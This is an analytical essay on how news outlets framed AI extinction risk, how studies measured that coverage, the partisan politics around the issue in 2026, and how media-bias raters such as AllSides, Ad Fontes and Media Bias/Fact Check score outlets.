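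Zai and colleagues applied two methods to the same articles, which few studies do, so their results show how much the choice of method matters. Besides coding the articles by hand, they ran a model that sorted the text into 100 topics by subject and emotional tone. Two of the researchers then assigned each topic to a frame based on its 15 most characteristic words. Both methods made progress the most common frame, at 35.5 percent by hand and 29.6 percent by machine, and both gave boon and bane a similar share. The software was much worse at identifying who was speaking, because it looked for names and reporters rarely name themselves in their own articles. Hand coding attributed 62.6 percent of the frames to journalists and 3.2 percent to politicians, while the software attributed 14.6 percent to journalists and 32.8 percent to politicians.

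The two methods also disagreed about tone. This is the more serious problem for the extinction frame, because only tone separates paradise from extinction within boon and bane. Coders mostly found the progress frame in its positive form, while the model found more of the negative form because it relied on the emotional charge of words without their context. An article about AI that detects tumours early, for example, could contain many negative words. The paper also contradicts itself about boon and bane. It reports that negative positions were more frequent in the automated coding of every frame, then that positive ones were more frequent there for boon and bane, so it gives no reliable figure for the extinction frame.

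### What the counts have found

The results below are hard to compare, mainly because the researchers were counting different things.

| Study | Material | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles that report a harm from AI, January 2022 to October 2024 | Any mention of an existential risk | 7.24% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | US articles that report a harm from AI, same period | Any mention of an AI system's safety problems, failures or limitations | 20.0% |
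| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles that mention AI, May 2022 to May 2023 | At least one semantic frame related to danger | 37.7% before ChatGPT, 44.8% after |
| Shen | 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles on all subjects, 2016 to 2025 | An AI word and a risk word | 0.31% in 2016, 7.70% in 2025 |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles centred on AI, July 2021 to June 2022 | A threat to the existence of humanity | "a few articles" |

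The figures of 7.24 and 7.70 percent measure very different things. Shen's is the share of a whole newspaper that mentions both AI and some kind of risk, including risks to investors. Only the 27-country study and the small sample from Vicsek and colleagues deal specifically with humanity's survival.

For the 27-country figure, Allaham and colleagues started with more than 1.2 million links to English-language articles and narrowed them to national news outlets with a suitable political rating. They could download only 42,853 of the remaining articles, about a quarter, because most of the others were behind paywalls or no longer online. Using GPT-4o, they identified a negative impact in 16,312 of the downloaded articles. About 1,180 of those, or 7.24 percent, mentioned an existential risk. If the other articles mentioned none, as one would expect, the share of all the downloaded articles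 was about 2.8 percent.

Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, were far more common, at 50.6 percent. Legal and rights-related risks followed at 32.9 percent, then cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, at 14.2 percent, and content safety at 8.3 percent. Existential risks ranked fifth, ahead of environmental risks at 1.9 percent. An article could fall into several categories.

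The fifth-place ranking covers only half of the original twelve categories. The researchers dropped the other six, including ethical risks and AI governance, because GPT-4o was not good enough at finding them, so where existential risk would rank among all twelve is unknown.

The classifier also made mistakes in the categories the researchers kept. Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of its catches that are real. The researchers required a recall of at least 0.70, and precision was only in the low to mid 0.60s for a few of the categories they kept. Missed cases lower the total and false catches raise it, so the errors partly cancel. If existential risk had a recall of 0.70 and a precision of 0.65, the true share would be 7.24 × 0.65 / 0.70, or about 6.7 percent. The true share is therefore unlikely to be much higher than the measured 7.24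 percent, unless the classifier did much worse on this category than the published thresholds suggest.

The 7.24 percent figure is probably too high an estimate of how common the extinction frame is, because the category includes losing control of AI in ways that lead to war, which some people would survive. An article also counts even if it mentions the danger only once and is otherwise about something else. The share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at about 9 percent, and lowest in Africa.

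The six-country study shows how different categories can make the extinction theme seem much more common. Its category for safety, failures and limitations covers 20 percent of the US articles that report a harm. GPT-4o matched the human labels for this category perfectly in the test sample, but the category includes both human extinction and complaints that ChatGPT's guardrails are easy to break. A report that "a fifth of coverage of AI harms is about AI safety" would be close to the truth, but many readers would wrongly take it to mean extinction.

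Before ChatGPT, the theme was rarer still, at least in prominent American newspapers. Vicsek and colleagues examined the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal and found that 46 percent of articles emphasised AI's benefits and 37 percent its costs. The most common complaint, in 53 percent of articles, was that AI did not work well enough, which is nearly the opposite of fearing that it will overpower everyone. Concerns about power and regulation appeared in 27 percent, and mass unemployment in only five articles. Nine in ten articles concentrated on the present, and the word "superintelligence" was almost absent. A Washington Post columnist's worry that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern" was unusual.

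The study's articles are all more than four years old and predate ChatGPT. Because the study appeared in 2026, people may mistakenly cite it as evidence that current coverage is cautious.

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after, using 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription. Danger-related frames rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all the semantic frames in sentences about AI. Both shares are small because most semantic frames in any text are about ordinary things such as making statements or using tools. The share of the frame for warnings tripled. Two annotators also read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the earlier sentences and about two thirds of the later ones.

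Much of this increase came from coverage of fraud, abuse and cheating in exams. The share of danger-related sentences about very broad or unspecified threats from AI, the group most likely to include extinction, roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 percent according to one annotator and from 16 to 30.5 percent according to the other. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, one day after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, so it includes coverage of the pause letter but almost none from the weeks when extinction was in the headlines.

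João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied coverage up to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their findings. Magalhães and Smit reject the idea that journalists simply hyped AI and propose the term "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the technology and journalists take part in the story they are telling. All three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change. The summary gives no frequencies, so it does not show how common the extinction frame was, but the idea of a drama suggests that a fairly rare theme might be memorable because it has the highest stakes and the clearest conflict.

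A report can describe AI as both deadly and inevitable. Magalhães argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, the journalists served the interests of large technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people who resist it.

### Why critics see a flood

People complained about alarmist AI coverage long before September 2026, though the evidence at the time was mostly against them. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen describes technologists who privately complained that coverage was relentlessly negative and obsessed with "killer robots". Yet a 2018 study of British news, from the institute that Nielsen directed, had found that nearly 60 percent of AI articles concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A later review of 30 studies found mostly positive coverage with an economic focus. Nielsen also cites the researcher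 Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has documented an "AI panic" in some outlets. Her work is compatible with these studies, because some outlets can publish alarmist stories even if most coverage isn't alarmist. Still, the technologists' complaint shows that people's impressions are poor evidence of how common such stories are.

A theme can also become much more visible while its share of coverage hardly changes. In Ryazanov and colleagues' sample, AI articles rose from an average of 132 a month before ChatGPT to 842 a month after. The abstract describes a tenfold rise, but these averages give a little over sixfold. Multiplying them by the share of articles with danger language gives about 50 such articles a month before and 377 after. The share rose by only seven percentage points, but a reader could have seen more than seven times as many articles with some mention of danger.

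The 27-country study found roughly 1,180 articles on extinction, or about 35 a month, even though paywalls and dead links had removed three quarters of the articles from its sample. No reader follows all 157 outlets, but someone who follows AI on social media may see the most alarming article from any of them. Even when the theme made up 3 percent of the coverage, that person would have had a new one nearly every day.

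Prominence probably widens the gap. These studies count an article at the top of a home page the same as one that almost nobody opened. Extinction is a more obvious choice than accounting software for the top of a page or the start of a broadcast, as Savannah Guthrie's opening words on *Today* showed. It is reasonable to expect more extinction on front pages than in AI coverage as a whole, but none of these studies compared the two. They also used only written articles, so they would have missed the television coverage of September 2026.

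Researchers usually remove duplicates as well. Ryazanov and colleagues deleted 4,827 complete or near-complete copies from the 15,539 articles they retrieved, nearly a third. This suits a study of what journalists write, because one agency report in twenty outlets is still one piece of writing. It is less suitable for measuring what readers see, because each outlet has its own audience. Several outlets ran AFP's story about Volker Türk, but a strict count would include it only once.

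Averages also hide short bursts of coverage. Vicsek and colleagues borrow the term "media storm" for a period in which one topic takes up a substantial part of the news. For example, a newspaper might normally publish 100 AI articles a month, three of them about extinction, and then publish 300 in a single month, 120 of them about extinction. Extinction would account for 40 percent of the paper's AI coverage that month, but 11 percent over the year and 6 percent over three years. A critic who described a flood of extinction stories at the end of that month and a researcher who later called extinction a minority theme would both be right.

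September 2026 may have been such a month, but the existing counts end too early to show it. The most recent sample found, Shen's, ends in December 2025 and does not separate extinction from other risks. The 27-country sample ended almost two years before Coxon resigned. A good count of that month may take a while, because researchers need time to collect and check articles. Vicsek and colleagues' paper came out more than three years after the last article in its sample.

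The older proportions may no longer hold, because the kinds of people who give the warnings have changed. In Zai and colleagues' hand-coded sample from 2020 to 2022, speakers from business and politics were the most euphoric about AI, while the apocalyptic view was relatively common among interest groups, citizens and experts from outside science. Journalists depend heavily on industry sources, who in those years were mostly positive about AI. In September 2026, however, the most quoted estimate of human extinction came from a researcher then working at Anthropic.

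## Whether the extinction frame belongs to the left or the right

Until late 2024, the extinction frame was not clearly associated with either political side in the United States, and some of the most apocalyptic examples came from conservative websites. By September 2026, liberals were much more likely than conservatives to worry that AI would end humanity, and President Trump had called the danger a hoax. But several well-known politicians and commentators did not fit this pattern, and Republicans and Democrats about equally wanted the government to keep AI under human control.

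### What left-rated and right-rated outlets reported up to 2024

The most detailed evidence on outlets is the American part of the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues. It covers 7,983 articles from 69 websites, published between January 2022 and October 2024, all of which report at least one harm from AI. (The paper also gives the number as 7,893, but its country totals add up only with the higher figure.)

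The researchers gave every article its website's overall rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. Left-centre websites supplied 53.4 percent of the articles, right-centre 22.6 percent and left 12.25 percent. The "least biased" and right groups supplied 5.8 percent each. GPT-4o then sorted the harms into seven categories of risk, and an article could fall into more than one. The table gives the four categories for which the paper reports exact shares at both ends of the scale.

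| Risk category | Left-rated articles | Right-rated articles | Chi-square, all five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% | 84.87 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% | 116.52 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% | 34.89 |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% | 13.55 |

The chi-square figure measures how much the counts in the five rating groups differ from what they would be if every group covered the risk equally often.

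Right-rated outlets wrote more about misuse and discrimination than left-rated ones, but the two groups meant different things. Most of their examples came from old political disputes. In left-rated articles, misuse meant that AI could "elevate extremist content" or help conspiracy theorists spread claims of voter fraud. In right-rated articles, it meant that the government would "make AI woke", or that chatbots would recommend the Washington Post and NPR over conservative outlets. On discrimination, left-rated outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that disadvantaged applicants of colour, and on police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error. Right-rated outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour.

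Right-centre outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more than any other group, at 40.2 percent, while right-rated outlets covered it least, so this coverage does not follow a simple left-right scale either. Right-centre outlets probably ranked highest because Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied more than nine in ten of the group's articles, and business publications write about jobs and markets.

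Extinction mostly belongs to a fifth category, AI system safety, failures and limitations. Coverage of this category also varied with the rating (chi-square 16.56, p = 0.002). If ratings made no difference, chance would produce variation at least that large in about two of every thousand samples. With almost 8,000 articles, though, even a slight difference can be statistically significant. Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is about 0.05 here, compared with 0.12 for discrimination. A significant result also doesn't establish that left and right differ. The result for misinformation was significant too, although the left and right shares were less than one percentage point apart.

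Right-rated and left-rated outlets did seem to cover different subjects within the safety category. Right-rated outlets concentrated on AI "annihilat[ing] humankind" or taking control of civilisation from people, while those rated left focused on systems that don't work properly, such as a ChatGPT without "a real moral compass". If this pattern is real, the extinction frame was more common in right-rated outlets at that time.

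This contrast calls for caution because Allaham and colleagues support it with examples rather than counts, so nobody knows how many right-rated articles mentioned extinction. The right-rated group has only about 460 articles. If a fifth of them fell into the safety category, as in the American sample overall, that would be about 90 articles, and only some of those would be about extinction.

Those articles also came from very few sites. Hot Air, NewsBusters, the Daily Caller, RedState and the Patriot Post supplied 430 of them, and no other right-rated site supplied more than 26. NewsBusters, which exists to criticise liberal bias in the media, accounts for a quarter of the group, which probably explains some of the complaints about NPR. The results therefore describe a handful of conservative websites better than conservative news as a whole. The p-value is also weaker evidence than it looks,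 because the test treats each article as independent, and articles from one site share editors and habits.

The wording of the examples is another weak point, because GPT-4o summarised the harms in each article instead of quoting them. Some of the phrases in the paper may therefore be the model's and not the outlet's. One right-rated example, the risk of "loss of control over human civilization", closely resembles wording in the open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause. The article's writer may just have been reporting the letter, as outlets of every rating did.

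Paywalls and dead links also shrank the sample, as they did in the 27-country study, and the researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the suitable articles. A website's overall rating may not accurately describe its articles about AI.

Two earlier studies cited by Allaham and colleagues don't settle whether the extinction frame belongs to the left or the right. In a 2018 British study by Brennen, right-leaning outlets stressed economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. Roe and Perkins examined British headlines about AI and ChatGPT in 2023 and found no strong polarisation.

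### Where politicians stood in autumn 2026

Trump's post of 14 September was much clearer than the next day's ABC newscast about what he was calling a hoax. He applied the word to "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), so he was rejecting the danger itself as well as the call to slow down. On a visit to Ireland shortly before, he had said more mildly that people were bringing up "things that won't happen", according to AllSides' *Trump downplays warnings of AI risks, citing rivalry with China* (2026), a summary of a BBC report.

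Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump also accused Democrats of stoking the panic over AI and that his AI adviser, David Sacks, has described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season.

Trump asked why the leaders of an industry would call for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks, who alleges regulatory capture, assumes the opposite, that regulation would help the companies asking for it. A supporter can believe the warnings are fake without choosing between these explanations, but they can't both account for the same executives' behavior.

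Other people on the right, including Senator Ted Cruz, took the danger seriously. In *Steve Bannon shares why he think AI development needs to be slowed*, Inskeep (2026) interviewed Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser who is still a Trump ally, about why he wants limits on AI development. In *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, Barrett (2026) reported that both men consider unchecked AI dangerous and think Washington is moving too slowly. This agreement doesn't show that Bannon expects extinction or supports the remedy that Sanders went on to propose.

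Sanders had taken up the subject before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. On 3 September, he said that the "future of humanity" must not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). In Entman's terms, the problem is the fate of humanity, but the cause is the concentration of wealth and power, which Sanders has criticized in other contexts for years.

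On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented a bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes its main provisions:

- a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity"
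- a pause in the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules
- federal approval before any company deploys an advanced system, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations

The bill's definition would put the extinction frame into law. It is also broad, since a system could meet the first half by being smarter than people, even if it couldn't harm anybody. The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies endorsed it, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. As a model for a solution, Sanders cited a conservative, Ronald Reagan, who had negotiated a nuclear treaty with a communist.

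The left was divided over this. Sanders and Natasha Lennard, who writes from the left, both distrust the companies, but Sanders sees the extinction warning as a reason to restrain them, while Lennard sees it as a distraction that helps them. Lennard and Trump both reject the frame but agree on almost nothing else. Cappelletti seems right that the debate has "scrambled political alliances".

News outlets divided only slightly more clearly along political lines. Two left-leaning sites focused on Trump's reaction: Salon's *Hoax* (2026) contrasted it with bipartisan calls for regulation, and Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) used a mocking verb. On the right, a Fox News column republished by WFMD accused NBC and ABC of dealing in "Forecasts, not facts". Every claim about extinction is a forecast, including Trump's assurance that it won't happen.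 The columnist also objected to the treatment of Trump, saying ABC had set him against "the big brains". But Fox Business had published one of the more alarming versions of Evan Hubinger's estimate, so the Fox brands carried both the alarm and an attack on it.

### What the polls found

Pollsters asked Americans several different questions about AI in September 2026, and the gap between the parties depended heavily on which one they asked.

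| Poll | What people agreed with | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | They were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| YouGov, September 2026 | The same | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| YouGov, 18 to 21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |
| AP-NORC, 24 to 28 September 2026 | AI in the US is developing "too fast" | 76% of Democrats | 54% of Republicans |

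The first two rows, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, are the most useful because they deal with extinction and allow a comparison over time. In 2023, conservatives were three points more worried than liberals, which is probably too small a difference to mean anything. By September 2026, liberals were 17 points more worried than conservatives, because liberal concern had risen by 19 points while conservative concern had hardly changed.

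YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported an even wider gap between Democrats and Republicans, 24 points, in the share who called AI risks "very serious", with independents at 45 percent. But "AI risks" can include job losses, fraud and pollution, so a Democrat could call them very serious while thinking extinction absurd. The 29 percent figure for Republicans also leaves out those who considered the risks fairly serious.

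The AP-NORC poll, by the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent chose "too fast" and 8 percent chose "too slow". The "too fast" share was 22 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, but it was still more than half, even though the president wants development to go faster. People may have had many reasons for their answer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to a truck driver in Minnesota who brought up *The Terminator* but said his chief concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

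The gap nearly disappeared on some questions. About eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Labow found similar shares in both parties. The parties also agreed about protecting workers and promoting innovation. The environment mattered more to Democrats, and competing with countries such as China mattered more to Republicans. Party therefore made little difference on goals that anyone could accept and more on questions that touched on an existing dispute.

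Small changes of wording can affect the level of concern a poll finds, as well as the gap between liberals and conservatives. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, which is higher than YouGov's figure even for liberals. The two polls used different methods and asked different questions, and it is easier to be concerned about a *potential threat* than about AI actually *causing the end* of humanity. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, added that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A newspaper that reported only the 73 percent would mislead readers about what people fear most.

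Most people seem to want something between Trump's position and a halt. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its poll as showing that people want to slow AI development but not stop it. The poll doesn't show how the public would judge the ban in Sanders's bill, since that ban applies to superintelligence, not AI in general.

### How party cues could sort opinion

A party cue is a signal from political leaders about which side of an issue their supporters should take. Few voters have the time or training to judge whether a company could control a system that nobody has built yet, so someone who trusts Trump can adopt his answer instead. This shortcut is sensible for questions of value, on which a voter and a leader may agree. It works less well for questions of fact, such as how likely extinction is, because a politician can share a voter's values and still be wrong about the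 risk.

Trump's posts gave an unusually strong cue because they linked AI to disputes on which his supporters had already made up their minds. Basu describes this as putting the debate into "partisan grammar" and notes that Trump listed AI fears alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. A supporter who already considered those hoaxes did not have to learn anything about AI to know what to think of it. The same cue can have the opposite effect on opponents. A Democrat who has heard Trump call climate change a hoax may take the word "hoax" as a reason to worry about AI.

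The usual result is sorting, in which opinions line up with party even if the total number of people holding each opinion stays the same. Suppose 50 of 100 Democrats and 50 of 100 Republicans worry about extinction. If 20 more Democrats begin to worry and 20 Republicans stop, half of the 200 people are still worried, but party membership now predicts who they are. (Sorting can also happen when people keep their opinion and change their party.)

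YouGov's figures fit only part of this account. If Trump had talked conservatives out of their fear, their figure should have fallen, but it barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent. The summer's news seems to have frightened liberals, and perhaps it would have frightened conservatives too without cues from the right. Or liberals may have had other reasons, such as technology executives' closeness to the Trump administration or concern about AI's environmental effects. Cappelletti cites polling in which the share of Americans highly concerned about those effects rose from 41 to 53 percent in a year, mainly because of Democrats. YouGov's two polls were three years apart, so they can't show when the gap between liberals and conservatives opened or whether the "hoax" posts contributed to it.

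Better evidence would come from interviewing the same people before and after 14 September. If Trump's cue mattered, opinions should have changed most among Republicans who had heard about the posts, and hardly at all among those who had not. A pollster without such a panel could ask the same question every week, in the same words, alongside a question on which Trump had given no cue. If the gap between the parties widened only on the first question, that would suggest the posts had an effect. If it was already wide in August, that would be evidence against one.

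Researchers could isolate the cause more cleanly by showing everyone the same statement about extinction and randomly attributing it to Trump, to Sanders or to nobody. Any difference between the groups would come from the name. This experiment would show whether a cue can move opinion, but not how much Trump's posts did.

For now, the strongest evidence against rapid sorting by party is the agreement about human control, which AP-NORC found ten days or more after the posts. This evidence is limited because a Republican who thinks a robot takeover is a fantasy can still want people in charge. Trump himself claimed that a smart president was enough control, and he did not argue that humans should give control up.

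Weak trust in the parties may also slow the process. According to Labow, 23 percent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders report that even among people who identified with a party, only about half thought that party was better equipped to handle AI. Political cues work best when people trust the sender and hear one message, but Republicans could hear conflicting messages about AI from Trump, who dismissed the danger, and Bannon, who insisted it was real.

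Allaham and colleagues take from political science the idea that an issue becomes politicised when positions on it are opposed, coverage is heavy and the public finds it relevant. Coverage was heavy in September 2026, and the polls suggest that the public was paying attention. Positions were also opposed, but not yet along party lines.

### "Super Intelligence" and the dispute with Fox

Words can signal party allegiance. An American who says "death tax" instead of "estate tax" probably reveals something about their politics. In September 2026, Trump began promoting such a word for AI.

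On 21 September Trump was already using "super intelligence" while dismissing the apocalypse warnings, according to Raw Story. The next day he told the United Nations General Assembly that the technology would be called that from then on. On 29 September he signed an executive order directing the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to AllSides' *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), which summarises a Fox Business report. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order did not change the legal definition of AI.

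Trump's term, "super intelligence," causes confusion because researchers already used "superintelligence" for the hypothetical systems that Coxon feared and Sanders wanted to ban. Trump applies his term to every AI system, including a chatbot that writes emails. A ban on superintelligence therefore sounds like a ban on all AI to anyone who uses the word as he does, while a promise to speed up super intelligence sounds to researchers like a promise to build the most dangerous system imaginable. Trump's usage also blurs the distinction between present and future systems that Hubinger's estimate depended on.

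Trump could reject the language of extinction and still accept some of the precautions that people who use it had asked for. On the day of the order, technology executives signed a separate accord on "SI" with him. The accord is voluntary, but Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

Two months later the dispute reached Fox News. On Saturday 28 November Trump complained that the network and its host Shannon Bream went out of their way to say "artificial intelligence", according to AllSides' *Disregarding Trump criticism, Fox host refers to 'AI' instead of 'super intelligence'* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article. Bream used the term again on her programme the next day. Brit Hume, another Fox figure, attacked the demand, and Newsweek's headline quoted him as saying "This Is America".

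The complaint suggests that Trump sees the word as a test of loyalty, or at least expects friendly media to adopt it. The response suggests that the word did not yet reliably indicate party. If presenters at the country's best-known conservative network avoid the term, a listener can't infer much about a speaker's politics from hearing "AI". Bream and Hume may have preferred the word their viewers understood. Their refusal is also weak evidence of how they view the danger, because a person can think extinction fears are ridiculous and still call the technology AI.

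Federal agencies are poor evidence as well, since their staff have to follow the order. Members of Congress, candidates and news presenters are better evidence because they can choose which term to use. If Republicans among them gradually adopt "super intelligence" and Democrats do not, the term will have come to signal party affiliation.

That would also make coverage harder to count. A researcher who searched only for "artificial intelligence" would miss articles that used the president's term throughout, and would miss more of them on the right if mainly conservative outlets adopted it. A search for "superintelligence" would return too many irrelevant articles. When the word was rare in newspapers, it was a fair sign that an article dealt with machines beyond human control, but in late 2026 it might appear in an article about a government department buying software.

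## How a news outlet is given a political rating

Allaham and colleagues took their political ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), whose staff read a sample of each website and score it. AllSides and Ad Fontes Media also rely on human readers. For example, the score of −4.07 that AllSides gives the technology magazine WIRED comes from the opinions of six people rather than from an algorithm.

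### AllSides

AllSides places each outlet in one of five categories (Left, Lean Left, Center, Lean Right and Right) and on a scale from −6 to +6. Center runs from −0.99 to +0.99, Left begins at −3, and Right begins at +3. More than 2,400 sources have a rating, according to AllSides' *Media Bias*.

AllSides has two main methods for rating an outlet. In an editorial review, six to nine people from the left, centre and right look through up to six months of the outlet's homepage, headlines, articles and photos for slant, sensationalism and one-sided choices of story. They discuss what they found and each give the outlet a numerical rating, and AllSides takes a weighted average. A smaller version of the review uses three people. In a blind survey, members of the public rate headlines and articles without seeing the outlet's name or branding. AllSides averages the ratings within each of five political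 groups and then across the groups.

Editorial reviewers know which outlet they are reading, so its reputation can influence them. Survey respondents don't know which outlet they are reading, but they see only a small sample of its work, without photos. The journalism institute Poynter (2021) reported that the respondents are also volunteers, whom AllSides finds through its own newsletter, website and social media.

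When the two methods disagree, the staff decide. Julie Mastrine, AllSides' marketing director, told Poynter that the company does not combine them "in any mathematical way". They usually count about equally, she said, and sometimes the panel counts for more. A survey of 761 people in December 2024 shows what this can mean. Respondents put the Washington Times at 0.04, almost exactly in the centre, while a three-person panel put it at 2.57, and AllSides left it at 2.00, Lean Right. (The same survey put Breitbart at 6.49, which is off the end of the published scale.)

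The decision on the Associated Press was closer. The December respondents put it at −2.03, or Lean Left, but AllSides kept its existing rating of −3.10, or Left, citing a survey from October (−3.72) and a panel from November (−2.67). A plain average of the three results would be −2.81, which is Lean Left. The two surveys were about two months apart but differ by 1.69 points, nearly the width of the Center category, so some of the movement in these ratings is probably noise.

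An outlet may have only an initial rating from a single reviewer, which AllSides calls its "lowest level of analysis". Each outlet's page lists the methods used and how confident AllSides is in the result. Readers can vote to agree or disagree with a rating, which is the closest thing to an appeal that the methods page describes. Many votes against a rating may prompt a new review, but they don't change the rating directly, because voters can see the outlet's name and are not a balanced sample of Americans.

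### Ad Fontes Media

Vanessa Otero, then a patent lawyer, drew the first Ad Fontes chart as a hobby in 2016. She recalled in an essay for Poynter that she rated the big cable news channels by watching every show they broadcast in one week.

The company now has 40 analysts, and *Content Analysis Methodology Paper* (Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work. A left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning analyst read the same article, score it separately and then compare scores. If the scores are within eight points of one another, the article gets the average. If not, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their minds. If they still can't agree, the article goes to another panel. The analysts can see which outlet published the article. Otero defended this to Poynter by saying that "No one encounters content blind".

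Each article gets a bias score from −42 to +42 and a separate reliability score from 0 to 64. The bias score reflects the political positions an article advocates, the language it uses, and what it includes or leaves out compared with other coverage. The latest paper divides the bias scale into nine categories of 12 points each, which would need 108 points, but the scale has only 84. *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis White Paper* (Otero, 2021) had seven categories, which total 84 points, so the company seems to have added two without adjusting the description.

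An outlet needs at least 15 scored articles for a full rating. Staff choose prominent ones, including opinion pieces, because those reach the most people. When calculating the outlet's score, Otero and colleagues give extra weight to unreliable articles and to those far from zero on bias, using a formula that the company keeps secret. They argue that a source is highly unreliable if even 5 percent of its information is inaccurate or fabricated, and that a source that is misleading or inaccurate a third of the time should get no credit for the rest. This is reasonable for reliability, but for bias it means that a few strongly slanted pieces can move the score of an outlet whose articles are mostly neutral.

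Ad Fontes adds new articles more often for popular outlets and has begun to phase out scores more than five years old. The paper lists an email address for suggestions but describes no appeal procedure.

Since 2023 Ad Fontes has also had an AI model, trained on more than 70,000 pieces of content that people had scored. It now scores about 150,000 articles a day for commercial customers, and its scores differ from the analysts' by about four points on average. Otero and colleagues consider this accurate because the analysts' own scores have a standard deviation of about three points. The model is the only software in the three systems that rates political leaning. It rates individual articles, while the human panels produce the outlet scores on the public chart.

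### Media Bias/Fact Check

MBFC has the most ratings, more than 11,000, and the most explicit formula. Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five news stories, then score the outlet from −10 (left) to +10 (right) in four categories. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the weights:

bias = 0.35 × economics + 0.35 × social values + 0.15 × balance of news reports + 0.15 × opinion pieces and loaded language

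A result within 1.9 points of zero is rated "Least Biased". Left-Center and Right-Center begin 2 points from zero, Left and Right at 5, and the extreme categories at 8. In MBFC's example, an outlet that scores −2.5 on economics, −7.5 on social values, −5 on news and 0 on opinion gets a result of about −4.25, or Left-Center.

The views an outlet promotes make up 70 percent of its score, and the way it reports makes up the other 30 percent. An outlet with neutral views on economics and society would score at most 3 points from zero, even if its news and opinion pages were as slanted as the scale allows. An outlet that scored −7.5 on both economics and social values but had perfectly balanced pages would score −5.25 overall, which is rated Left.

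*Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) objects to the economic scale in particular. The July version it quotes defined the far left end as "no corporatism, extreme regulation, and full government ownership of industries". By 19 August, MBFC was using a definition of communism based on common ownership. But in the categories nearer the centre, MBFC still treats support for regulation as left-wing and deregulation as right-wing. An outlet that campaigned for strict AI rules could therefore move left on this scale even if its only aim was human survival.

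People do all the scoring at Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), and its primary editor has the final say on every rating. MBFC permits tools like ChatGPT for copyediting. Its form of appeal is a promise to correct factual errors when someone provides credible evidence. The current method applies only to reviews since January 2025, so older ratings may be based on a different one.

MBFC also scores factual reporting, with 40 percent of the weight on failed fact checks, 25 percent each on sourcing and transparency, and 10 percent on one-sidedness. Its separate "credibility" rating depends more directly on politics, with a Least Biased outlet earning three points and a Left or Right outlet only one. Two equally accurate outlets can get different credibility scores because of their politics.

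### WIRED in all three systems

WIRED covers technology, including AI, but also writes a good deal about politics.

| Rater | Label | Score | Distance from zero to the left end | Latest review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides | Left | −4.07 | 68% | February 2025 |
| Ad Fontes Media | Skews Left | −6.86 | 16% | Continuing |
| MBFC | Left-Center | −3.0 | 30% | August 2025 |

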